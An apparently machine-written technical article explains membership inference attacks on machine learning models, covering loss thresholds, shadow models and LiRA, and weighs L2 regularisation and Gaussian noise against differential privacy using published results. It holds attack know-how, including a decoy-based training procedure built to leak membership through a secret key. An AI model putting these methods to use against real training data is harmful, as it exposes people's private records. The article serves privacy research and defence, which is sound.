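# Gaussian noise and L2 regularisation as defences against membership inference

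## Membership inference, the two defences and what counts as a guarantee

A membership inference attack guesses whether a given record was in a machine learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record, for example one patient's hospital file, and has some access to the trained model, often limited to sending it inputs and reading its predictions. The guess can beat chance because models tend to be more confident and accurate on records they trained on than on new ones.

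Two defences that take little compute aim to shrink that difference. Gaussian noise injection adds random numbers from a normal distribution somewhere in training, or to the model's answers. L2 regularisation adds a term to the training objective that grows with the squared size of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Both are long-established ways to improve a model's predictions on new data, and both often lower the success rate of the attacks that researchers try. Neither, on its own, guarantees a limit on what a stronger attacker could learn about one person, and experts disagree about how serious a weakness this is.

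### What membership gives away

Learning whether a record was in a model's training set can reveal private information when everyone in the data set has something in common. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that works out the right dose of a medicine and was trained on the records of patients with one disease. Anyone who can establish that a particular person's record was in that training set learns that the person has the disease.

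Shokri and colleagues also tried the attack on real hospital data. The state of Texas had released 67,330 records of hospital stays, each with 6,170 yes-or-no features, including diagnoses such as schizophrenia, external causes of injury such as drug misuse, and the procedures the patient underwent. They used a Google service to train a model on 10,000 of the records to predict which of 100 procedures was a patient's main one. They tested the attack on equal numbers of members (records in the training data) and non-members (records outside it), so accusing records at random would be right half the time. Their accusations were right about 66% of the time overall, and more than 85% of the time for over 20 of the 100 procedures.

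Some leaks fall outside this definition. Suppose a model learns a strong link between a visible trait and a genetic disease. Anyone can then make a good guess about the genes of everybody with that trait, including people whose records were not in the training data. Shokri and colleagues point out that no useful model can avoid this, because its purpose is to find such links. Membership inference concerns only the extra risk a person takes on by allowing their record to be used for training.

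### The membership game and its scores

Researchers pin the attack down as a game between a challenger and an attacker. In the version of Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, it runs like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set of n records from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, they pick a record at random from the training set. On tails, they draw a fresh record from the population.
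3. The attacker receives the record, access to the model, the number n and knowledge of the population, and guesses which way the coin fell.

The population and n are the same whichever way the coin falls, so any edge the attacker gets has to come from the model.

Suppose an attacker plays 2,000 rounds, 1,000 with members and 1,000 with non-members, and guesses "member" for 700 of the members and 500 of the non-members. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of members the attacker correctly identifies, is 70%. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members the attacker wrongly labels as members, is 50%.

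Attack accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right. Here the attacker is right about 700 members and 500 non-members, so its accuracy is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. Random guessing would get 50%.

Attacker advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so an attack with a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.50 has an advantage of 0.20. An advantage of 0 means the attack does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right. When members and non-members are equally common, advantage equals twice the accuracy minus one.

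Measuring TPR at low FPR requires an attack that gives each record a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. The evaluator sets a threshold that only one non-member in 1,000 exceeds, then counts the members above it. If 84 of 1,000 members exceed the threshold, the attack has a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for this measure on the grounds that an attacker who can identify even a few people as members with near certainty has already done damage. Some papers instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR for every threshold, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

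### Three attacks, from weakest to strongest

The simplest attack, from Yeom and colleagues, calls a record a member if the model's loss on it falls below a fixed threshold. For a classifier, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so it is 0.01 for a probability of 0.99 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Training lowers the loss on members directly and on other records only indirectly, so a low loss suggests membership. The attack needs one query per record and works best when the generalisation gap, training accuracy minus test accuracy, is wide.

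The loss attack can reliably identify non-members but not members, because some records are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them. Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The attack was 60% accurate overall. Of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack labels most confidently as members, only 48% were members, slightly worse than chance. Of the 1% with the highest loss, all were non-members, as the attack predicted.

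Shadow models, an idea from Shokri and colleagues, give the attacker more information. The attacker trains several imitations of the target model on data of the same kind, and knows which records are in each one's training set because they chose the data. They query each imitation with its own training records and label the outputs "in", then query it with other records and label those outputs "out". Finally, they train one classifier for each class the target can predict to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs, and apply these classifiers to the target's outputs.

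The attack can work even when the attacker has no real data from the same source as the target model's training data. Shokri and colleagues tested it on a Google-trained model that sorts shoppers into 100 purchase styles. When the attacker had real data from the same source, 93.5% of the records the attack identified as members were members. The figure was 79.5% when the attacker had only summary statistics about the population. It was 89.6% when the attacker made up records by altering random ones until the target model classified them with high confidence, though this version found only about half of the members.

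The shadow-model classifier still applies one rule to every record in a class. Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which handles each record separately by comparing how models usually behave on that record when they have trained on it and when they haven't.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of data, so that half of them include the target record and half do not.
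2. From each one the attacker reads off the probability p that it gives to the record's right answer, and rescales it as φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas the rescaled values roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models.
4. The attacker queries the real target, computes its rescaled value φ_obs, and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second:

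$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{obs} \mid \mu_{in}, \sigma_{in}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{obs} \mid \mu_{out}, \sigma_{out}^2)}$$

A large Λ indicates membership. LiRA uses a ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the likelihood ratio gives the highest true positive rate possible at any fixed false positive rate. LiRA approximates this optimal test, since it uses one number per query instead of the whole model.

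Two made-up photographs show why it helps to compare the target with models that did and didn't train on the same photograph. For the first, an unusual photograph, models that trained on it give rescaled confidence values around 6 and models that didn't give values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target gives 5, so the likelihood ratio is about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For the second, an easy photograph, the averages are 6.2 and 6.0, again with a standard deviation of 1. The target gives 6, so the ratio is 0.98, which is essentially no evidence either way. A loss threshold would wrongly rank the second photograph as the more likely member, because the target is more confident on it.

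Carlini and colleagues ran all three attacks against the same models. CIFAR-100 is a harder sister of CIFAR-10, with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

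On accuracy the three look like near neighbours. At a low false positive rate they are hardly the same kind of thing. (The margin was much thinner on text: against a small language model, LiRA reached 1.4%, and the loss threshold 0.1%.)

LiRA requires a lot of computation. The experiments used 256 shadow models, which took about six minutes each for the CIFAR models, or roughly a day of computing. The same shadow models can be used to test every record, provided that each record is in half of the training sets. An "offline" version needs less computation because it skips the "in" models and tests only whether the target's confidence is unusually high for a model that never trained on the record. At an FPR of 0.1%, its true positive rate was at most a fifth lower than the full attack's.

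Five years on, LiRA is still the primary benchmark for new attacks, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes it as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability. RMIA, a newer attack, achieves comparable power with fewer shadow models, but Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, report that no newer attack outperforms LiRA when the attacker can train more than 128 shadow models. Large language models are harder to attack, partly because training hundreds of them is impractical. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled LiRA up to models with a billion weights. The attack worked, but its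 AUC stayed under 0.7 in practical settings.

### The L2 penalty

Write θ for the list of all the model's weights and f(θ) for the ordinary training loss. L2 regularisation replaces f with

$$f_{reg}(\theta) = f(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|_2^2$$

where the last factor is the sum of the squared weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. Most neural networks train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD): at each step the computer takes a small batch of records, works out the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way. The gradient of the penalty is simply λθ. With a learning rate α, which sets the size of the step, the update becomes

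$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,(\nabla f(\theta_t) + \lambda\theta_t) = (1 - \alpha\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_t)$$

So every step first shrinks all the weights by the same small proportion and then applies the usual correction from the data. This shrinking is why L2 regularisation is also called weight decay. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the value in the baseline models of Jebreel and Sánchez, a single step multiplies each weight by 0.99995. Over 10,000 steps, a weight that received no correction from the data would lose about 39% of its size.

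*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proved that L2 regularisation and weight decay are the same thing only for plain SGD. The optimiser Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter's AdamW fixes this by shrinking the weights in a separate step. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) still opens with this distinction. Privacy papers often report λ alone, which means little without the optimiser and the learning rate. The formula also varies. Shokri and colleagues write the penalty without the factor of one half, so their λ has twice the effect of the same value in the version that includes it.

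### Five places to put the noise

Gaussian noise is less of a single defence than the L2 penalty is. The recipe is always to add draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, but the draws can go in at five points:

- Inputs. Each training record gets fresh noise before the model processes it. A variant multiplies the values by random factors instead, and *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) reports a test of that variant against a shadow-model attack on CIFAR-10.
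- Activations, the intermediate values that one layer of a network passes to the next. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) analyses noise at the input and at every hidden layer, where each layer's noise carries through into the layers after it.
- Gradients. The noise goes into each update during training. This is where DP-SGD, the standard private training method, puts it, after clipping each record's gradient to a fixed maximum length.
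- Weights. The noise can go in at every training step, or into the learned model itself, an option that Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *More Than Privacy*, mention among the uses of differential privacy.
- Outputs. The model trains as usual, and its owner perturbs only the answers that outsiders get to see. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) proposes this for models that look for security flaws in code: clamp extreme loss values, then add noise to the loss and to the logits, the raw scores behind the predicted probabilities.

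Ordinary machine learning most often adds noise to activations, according to *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2021), and does so to improve prediction, not privacy. Privacy work has tended to add noise elsewhere. The first defences against membership inference concerned genome data and added carefully designed noise to the published data set, according to *Sampling Attacks* (2020). Later proposals added noise to a model's outputs or its training gradients.

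Values of σ cannot be compared directly across these places. Noise of scale 0.1 might be invisible when added to a pixel but ruin a model when added to its weights. Privacy depends on the size of the noise relative to the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the quantity the noise is added to.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a proved limit on how much one record can change the probability of any output of an algorithm. Let M be a randomised algorithm, and let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible outputs,

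$$\Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in T] + \delta$$

This means that replacing one person's record with another makes no outcome more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. When M is a training procedure, its output is the trained model. A small ε means strong privacy.

The formula applies directly to membership inference. For any attacker and any record, let T be the set of models that would lead the attacker to call the record a member. The formula then becomes TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. At ε = 1, an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% can have a true positive rate of at most about 0.27%, plus δ. At ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the bound at the same false positive rate is 298% and no longer limits the attacker. A guarantee is vacuous when its ε is so large that it rules out no attack.

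The allowance δ has to be tiny. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, note that an algorithm that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n. For this reason, δ is usually set far below 1/n.

The rates in that inequality also differ from the ones in the table above. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) stress in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that these rates are probabilities over the randomness of the algorithm and the attacker, with the data set and the target record held fixed. The limit holds even for the most exposed person in the worst data set, whereas an ordinary attack experiment averages over thousands of records. The limit applies to the training procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting one trained model.

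The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for tables from the 2020 census. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, explains how to assess claims of differential privacy.

### Heuristic and proved defences

A heuristic defence rests on experiments against known attacks, while a proved defence comes with a statement, like the formula above, that covers all attacks. Jebreel and Sánchez class weight decay as heuristic, along with the other standard remedies for overfitting. Gaussian noise is heuristic when someone picks σ by trial and error, but it can be part of a proof when someone first bounds the effect a single record can have and then scales σ to that bound.

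Supporters of the L2 penalty argue that a model that doesn't overfit treats members and non-members alike, which leaves an attacker little to tell them apart by and usually improves the model's predictions as well. Jebreel and Sánchez found that a combination of remedies for overfitting weakened LiRA considerably while preserving accuracy.

Gaussian noise is meant to blur whatever difference remains, at whichever of the five points the model's owner can access.

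Those who demand a proof reply that a defence which stops existing attacks may fail against later ones, and that a good average result does not help the person whose record leaks. Shokri and colleagues had already argued that differentially private models are secure against membership inference by construction, though small values of ε may greatly reduce accuracy.

Aerni and colleagues ran DP-SGD with so little noise that its guarantee was vacuous, and judged it purely as a heuristic. They found that, at similar accuracy, it protected the most exposed records better than any of the five heuristic defences they compared it with.

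## The case for the L2 penalty: less overfitting leaves less to detect

Defenders of the L2 penalty can accept that clipping and noise better protect the most exposed records, and still argue that most of the leakage comes from overfitting, which the model's owner wants to reduce anyway. Shokri and colleagues made this point when they introduced the attack, noting that privacy and accuracy usually conflict but that reducing overfitting helps both.

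### A wide gap always leaks

The link between overfitting and membership inference is a theorem, and for classifiers the proof takes a few lines. Take an attacker who learns only whether the model classifies a record correctly. They call the record a member if the model gets it right and a non-member if the model gets it wrong. Their true positive rate is the share of training records that the model gets right, which is its training accuracy. Their false positive rate is the share of fresh records that it gets right, which is its test accuracy. Advantage is the difference between the two rates, so

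$$\text{advantage} = \text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy} = \text{generalisation gap}$$

Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version, for any loss that never exceeds some bound B. Their attacker looks up the model's loss ℓ on the record and answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B, so a high loss makes that answer more likely. Write L_train for the average loss on training records and L_pop for the average loss on fresh records. The attacker answers "member" for a share 1 − L_train/B of the members and a share 1 − L_pop/B of the non-members. Subtracting gives

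$$\text{advantage} = \frac{L_{pop} - L_{train}}{B}$$

If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as 0, then B is 1 and the formula reduces to the one for classifiers.

The equality holds for this one crude attacker, so the gap is a lower bound on what the best attacker can achieve. Rounding, blurring or withholding the model's probabilities doesn't lower that bound, because the crude attack needs only the predicted label from the model. When Shokri and colleagues had the model return only its top label, their attack was still right 66% of the time on the shopping data and 73% of the time on the hospital data. To lower the bound, the owner has to narrow the gap or return wrong labels.

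Models that predict a quantity, such as a drug dose, obey a similar rule. Yeom and colleagues assumed that the model's errors follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ_S on training records and a larger σ_D on new ones. An attacker who knows both values and guesses whichever is likelier gets an advantage that depends only on the ratio r = σ_D/σ_S:

$$\text{advantage} = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(r\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right)$$

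Here erf(x) is the probability that a normal variable falls within x√2 standard deviations of its mean. The advantage is about 0.05 if errors are 10% larger on new records, and about 0.32 if they are twice as large. Yeom and colleagues checked the curve on decision trees and on ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. They used gene measurements from rats' eyes, film ratings from Netflix, and the records of 4,819 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. The measured advantage followed the curve when the attacker knew both error sizes.

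### What the penalty does to one record's loss

A two-class classifier computes a score z from its weights and turns it into a probability p(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Smaller weights give smaller scores, and therefore less extreme probabilities. For example, a score of 4.6 gives a probability of 0.99, while a score of 2.3 gives 0.91.

Shrinking a model's scores hides very little on its own. Halving every score in a finished model leaves the records in the same order, so the attacker only has to move the threshold. Shokri and colleagues tried something similar, dividing the model's scores by 20 before converting them to probabilities. This leaves every predicted label unchanged, and the accuracy of their attack on the shopping data fell only from 92% to 84%.

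The more important effect happens during training, where the penalty limits how far the model can bend towards any single record. Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023), in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, worked out the size of the bend for logistic regression, a linear classifier, with an L2 penalty. Pick one record whose right answer y is 0 or 1. Let z_out be the score the model would give it after training on all the other records, and z_in the score after training on this record as well. When the records and the weights are both very numerous, the two scores are related by

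$$z_{in} = z_{out} + \gamma\,\big(y - p(z_{in})\big)$$

So training on a record pulls its score towards the right answer by an amount proportional to the remaining error. The positive number γ sets the strength of the pull. γ gets smaller as λ grows, because the penalty limits how far the weights move.

Suppose a model that never trained on a certain record gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of 0.69. With γ = 20, adding the record to the training data raises the probability to 0.89 and cuts the loss to 0.11. With γ = 1, the probability rises only to 0.60 and the loss falls only to 0.51. An attacker who looks at losses can therefore detect membership much more easily when γ = 20.

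Neural networks have no such formula, but Tan and colleagues saw the same separation in them. They trained 20 copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and recorded the losses after 15, 25, 50 and 250 epochs (passes through the training data). Losses fell on both training and unseen pictures, but faster on the training pictures. The attacker's advantage could keep growing after the test error had stopped changing, so an owner who watches only the test error would miss some of the leak.

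### The original experiment

Shokri and colleagues tested the penalty in the same paper that introduced the attack. They trained their own neural networks with one hidden layer on the shopping and hospital data, and attacked them with shadow models. The advantage column below converts their attack accuracy into the measure used here.

| Data | λ | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Attacker advantage |
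|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0 | 66% | 92% | 0.84 |
| Shopping | 0.0001 | 68% | 87% | 0.74 |
| Shopping | 0.001 | 72% | 77% | 0.54 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 63% | 53% | 0.06 |
| Hospital | 0 | 55% | 83% | 0.66 |
| Hospital | 0.0001 | 56% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Hospital | 0.0005 | 57% | 73% | 0.46 |
| Hospital | 0.001 | 56% | 66% | 0.32 |
| Hospital | 0.005 | 35% | 52% | 0.04 |

Up to a point, the L2 penalty reduces the attacker's advantage without reducing accuracy, as the theory predicts. On the shopping data, λ = 0.001 made the model six percentage points more accurate and cut the attacker's advantage by more than a third. On the hospital data, the same λ halved the advantage and left the model slightly more accurate than the undefended one. None of the other defences tested improved test accuracy. When λ was limited to values that did not reduce accuracy, returning only the top label protected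 better than the penalty on the shopping data but worse on the hospital data.

Only part of this protection comes without a loss of accuracy. At the L2 setting that gave the most accurate model on the shopping data, the attacker was still right 77% of the time. Reducing the attack to near chance lowered accuracy by nine points from that peak, and doing so on the hospital data ruined the model. Shokri and colleagues concluded that regularisation was necessary and useful, and that model owners should apply it carefully.

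### Photographs, digits and tweets

In *Effectiveness of L2 Regularization in Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Chandrinos, Loi and colleagues (2024) compared the penalty with differentially private training on three tasks. They trained every model five times at each of six values of λ, with both Adam and DP-Adam, the Adam version of DP-SGD. Like Shokri and colleagues, they write the penalty without the factor of one half.

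Their hardest task was CIFAR-10, for which they used a small network with three convolutional layers. The table gives their averages and the gap between the two accuracy columns.

| Training | λ | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap | Attacker advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | 81.2% | 72.6% | 8.6 | 9.25% |
| Adam | 0.001 | 77.6% | 73.3% | 4.3 | 5.76% |
| Adam | 0.002 | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 | 3.26% |
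| Adam | 0.003 | 69.3% | 67.8% | 1.5 | 2.05% |
| Adam | 0.004 | 66.5% | 66.0% | 0.5 | 1.75% |
| Adam | 0.005 | 64.6% | 64.0% | 0.6 | 1.21% |
| DP-Adam | 0 | 61.4% | 59.7% | 1.7 | 2.01% |

The top row illustrates the theorem. An attacker who accuses every picture that the model classifies correctly accuses 81.2% of members and 72.6% of non-members, for an advantage of 8.6%. The attack by Chandrinos and colleagues reached 9.25%, so everything else the model revealed added only 0.65 points. In every row the measured advantage is slightly above the gap, as expected if the gap is a floor. Across their experiments they report a correlation of 0.93 between the gap and the advantage, which is useful to have, though the theorem nearly guarantees it.

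At λ = 0.001, the penalty again improved both privacy and accuracy, cutting the advantage by more than a third and raising accuracy slightly. The result at λ = 0.003 is the best evidence for the penalty. The advantage was 2.05%, nearly the same as the differentially private model's 2.01%, but accuracy was about eight percentage points higher. At λ = 0.005, the penalised model had the lowest advantage in the table and was still more accurate than the private one, though its accuracy was 8.6 points below the undefended model's. Combining the penalty with DP-Adam reduced the advantage to between 1.45% and 1.75%, with accuracy a point or two below that of DP-Adam alone.

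The penalty did even better on tweets. The task was to label posts as toxic or harmless, using more than 54,000 tweets, some of which the researchers had deliberately given biased labels. Without a penalty, the model reached 97.9% accuracy on its training data and 90.6% on new tweets, and the advantage was 8.16%. With λ = 0.0001, the advantage fell to 1.53% and accuracy on new tweets rose to 91.5%. Larger values reduced the advantage to about 0.73%, but accuracy was one to two points lower than with no penalty. (These values of λ follow the paper's results table; its prose misprints them as ten times larger.) DP-Adam reduced the advantage further, to 0.25%, but its accuracy was only 78.6%.

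On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the L2 penalty made little difference. The small network had almost no gap between training and test accuracy to begin with (94.6% against 94.0%), and the attacker's advantage stayed between 1.48% and 1.90% for every value of λ, with or without DP-Adam. This is what the theory predicts, since a penalty against overfitting should have little effect on a model that doesn't overfit. At the two largest values of λ, the ordinary network did slightly better on new digits than on its training digits, yet the attacker still had an advantage of 1.87% and 1.62%. Part of that could be chance, which would give an advantage of about 1% with 10,000 non-members if the attack chose its threshold on the same records it was scored on. The difference between 1.21% and 2.01% in the CIFAR-10 table therefore means little.

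There are three bigger problems with reading this study as a win over differential privacy.

Chandrinos and colleagues measure privacy only as an average. An advantage of 1.21% on CIFAR-10 could mean either that the attacker learns almost nothing about anybody, or that they identify about 600 of the 50,000 training pictures with certainty and learn nothing about the others. The study doesn't report true positive rates at low false positive rates, which would distinguish these cases. It also doesn't name the attack used, so it is hard to know how close the attack came to LiRA's performance.

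For the image tasks, the researchers also replaced Adam with DP-Adam without changing the learning rate, batch size or number of epochs. Noisy training usually needs its own settings, so the lack of tuning may have contributed as much as the noise to the drop from 72.6% to 59.7%.

Chandrinos and colleagues do not report ε. They give the noise level and clipping bound for the tweet model (1.1 and 1.0) but neither for the image models. Without ε, readers cannot tell whether the private models' guarantee was strong enough to justify their lost accuracy. The researchers do acknowledge that the L2 penalty has no formal guarantee and may not be enough for models that are prone to overfit because data are scarce.

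### Two smaller tests

In the master's thesis *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (University of New Brunswick), Shuvo (2021) applied the L2 penalty to a logistic regression classifier of handwritten digits. Shuvo writes the parameter as if it multiplied the penalty, but the results make sense only if it is an inverse strength, as in some software packages, so that a smaller number means a stronger penalty. As Shuvo lowered the parameter from 0.05 to 0.000001, training accuracy fell from 100% to 94% and test accuracy rose from 86% to 91%, which shrank the gap from 14 points to 3. The "attack accuracy" fell from about 100% to 54% when the attack model was itself a logistic regression, and to 70% when it was a neural network.

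The "attack accuracy" in those last figures is only the true positive rate. A useless attack that labels every record a member would score 100%, so a fall means little without the false positive rate, which the thesis does not give for this experiment. The narrowing of the gap is a more solid result. Test accuracy also improved up to the end of the range tested, so the penalty had not yet begun to harm this model's performance.

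*Towards Securing Machine Learning Models Against Membership Inference Attacks* tested an L2 penalty of λ = 0.01 combined with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. On CIFAR-10, after 100 epochs, the combination reduced the attack's AUC from 0.741 to 0.573, close to chance, but test accuracy fell from 66% to 44%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of dropout, and the accuracy figures differ from one passage of the paper to another, but the loss of accuracy under this heavy regularisation was plainly large.

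The choice of λ probably explains part of it. The authors tried 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 and kept the smallest, whereas Shokri and colleagues and Chandrinos and colleagues had found privacy gains without a loss of accuracy at 0.001 or below. In the same experiments, stopping the undefended training after 38 epochs instead of 100 lowered the AUC from 0.741 to 0.625, about two thirds of the improvement that the penalty and dropout achieved together.

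### Larger models

People usually worry that large models have more room to memorise. Tan and colleagues confirmed this worry for models tuned for accuracy alone. They widened networks for shopping records, CIFAR-10 images and translation, and stopped training each one when its accuracy on held-out data peaked. Wider networks generally made fewer mistakes on new data but gave the attacker a larger advantage.

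The result changed when they also tuned the regularisation for privacy. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of different widths and stopped each one when the attacker's advantage reached a fixed value, such as 0.1. The wider networks reached it in fewer epochs and had lower test error at that point. When they compared networks at the same test error instead, the attacker had less advantage against the wider ones. Large networks seem to learn the general pattern in the data faster than they memorise individual records, so an owner who stops training early gets a model that has learned most of the pattern and memorised little.

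The neural networks in these experiments were regularised by early stopping, not an L2 penalty. The evidence on L2 comes from Tan and colleagues' calculations for logistic regression, where a few features carry the signal and many faint ones carry none. There, too, larger models offered a better trade-off between accuracy and exposure to membership inference once the L2 penalty was strong enough. Tan and colleagues do not claim that this holds for every model or regulariser, and they advise against relying on early stopping alone for privacy.

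They also proved that, for any fixed λ, the advantage of an attacker who applies one loss threshold to every record approaches 1 when the number of weights grows much faster than the number of records. A penalty that protects a small model can therefore give almost no protection to a large one, so the owner has to raise λ as the model grows.

That may be why the small penalties in everyday use do so little. *ImpMIA* (2025) compared CIFAR-10 models trained with no weight decay and with the common value of 0.0001. The attack's AUC was 0.81 for both. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, weight decay lowered the true positive rate only from 2.93% to 2.76%.

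Strong penalties weaken attacks on larger image models, but they can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), raising the weight decay on CIFAR-100 models weakened both attacks tested, but test accuracy dropped from 76% to 65% and then to 55%. The authors judged it impractical in general to use an L2 penalty strong enough to be an effective defence.

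The penalty's clearest failure so far is on language models. LoRA adapts a large language model to a new task with little compute by training a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) applied weight decay to the added weights at values from 0.0001 to 0.1. The best attack's AUC changed by less than 0.01, and the model's performance barely changed. The paper also cites earlier work in which weight decay made image classifiers more vulnerable. Varying λ a thousandfold had almost no effect on performance or privacy, which suggests that the penalty was barely acting on these models. The result is therefore stronger evidence against weight decay as people use it for LoRA than against the idea that less overfitting means less leakage.

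### Leaks without a gap

The theorem guarantees a leak when the gap between training and test accuracy is wide, but it does not guarantee privacy when the gap is narrow. Shokri and colleagues found that a model with a smaller gap can leak more. They used Google's and Amazon's services to train models on the same shopping records. Google's model had a training accuracy of 99.9% and a test accuracy of 65.6%, a gap of 34 points, while one of Amazon's models had 100% and 50.4%, a gap of 50 points. For the typical class, 94% of the records that the attack identified as members of the training set were members when the target was Google's model, compared with 84% for Amazon's. Shokri and colleagues attributed the difference to the type and structure of the models, which the two companies did not disclose.

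Yeom and colleagues took this to an extreme with a training procedure designed to leak membership. For each training record, the procedure uses a secret key to scramble the record into a meaningless decoy and to pick an arbitrary label for it. It then trains the model on the real records and the decoys together. An attacker who holds the key can test a record by scrambling it the same way, sending the result to the model and checking whether the model returns the label the key picks for it.

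With three keys and a large enough network, this attacker had an advantage of at least 0.9 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The decoys lowered the models' accuracy by between 1.4 and 4.7 points. No honest owner would train a model this way, but the result shows that a small generalisation gap does not rule out membership leakage. On MNIST the gap was under two points, yet anyone with the keys could still identify nearly all of the training set.

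## The case for Gaussian noise: blurring the difference between members and non-members

The decoy experiment showed that a model with almost no generalisation gap can still reveal which records are members. If training cannot remove the difference between members and non-members, random noise might still hide it. The effect depends on when the owner adds the noise. Noise added during training changes what the model learns but is no longer present when an attack takes place, while noise added to the outputs changes only the model's answers. Both are called noise injection, but evidence that one works does not show that the other does.

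### Noise during training acts like a penalty

Linear regression predicts a number w·x from a record's features x and the model's weights w. Suppose that at every training step the computer adds fresh Gaussian noise η, of scale σ, to every feature. The squared error on a record whose right answer is y becomes (y − w·x − w·η)². The noise has mean zero, so averaging over it leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w\cdot(x+\eta))^2\big] = (y - w\cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$$

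The extra term is an L2 penalty. In this model, noise of scale 0.03 has the same effect as λ = 0.0009 when the penalty is written without the factor of one half. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that small input noise has a related effect on neural networks, where it penalises outputs that change sharply when the inputs change a little.

The case for training noise is therefore much the same as the case for the L2 penalty, and it has similar limits. Noise can narrow the generalisation gap, but the equation does not show that it hides a record the model has learned despite the noise.

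Shuvo tested training noise on handwritten digits, using 9,000 training images, a feed-forward network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network. Shuvo put a layer of Gaussian noise after the output layer, retrained at several noise scales and ran a shadow-model attack each time. The table shows each network without noise and at the highest noise scale tried. Recall is the same as the true positive rate.

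| Network | σ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Attack recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0 | 100% | 91.4% | 8.6 | 97% |
| Feed-forward | 1.5 | 96.2% | 91.9% | 4.4 | 46% |
| Convolutional | 0 | 94.3% | 93.0% | 1.3 | 77% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 0.0 | 56% |

On the feed-forward network, the attack's recall fell by half without lowering test accuracy, which peaked at 93.6% with a noise scale of 0.8. The convolutional network did much worse, losing 18 points of accuracy while the attack's recall fell by 21 points. Shuvo also tried adding the noise after the feed-forward network's hidden layer, which raised test accuracy further, to 94.4%, but weakened the attack less.

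The noise layer sits at the network's output but is active only during training. Shuvo notes that it has no effect at test time, so an attacker who queries the finished model receives its exact probabilities. Any effect the layer had on the attack therefore came from changing the weights, as a regulariser does, and the narrower gaps in the table are consistent with this.

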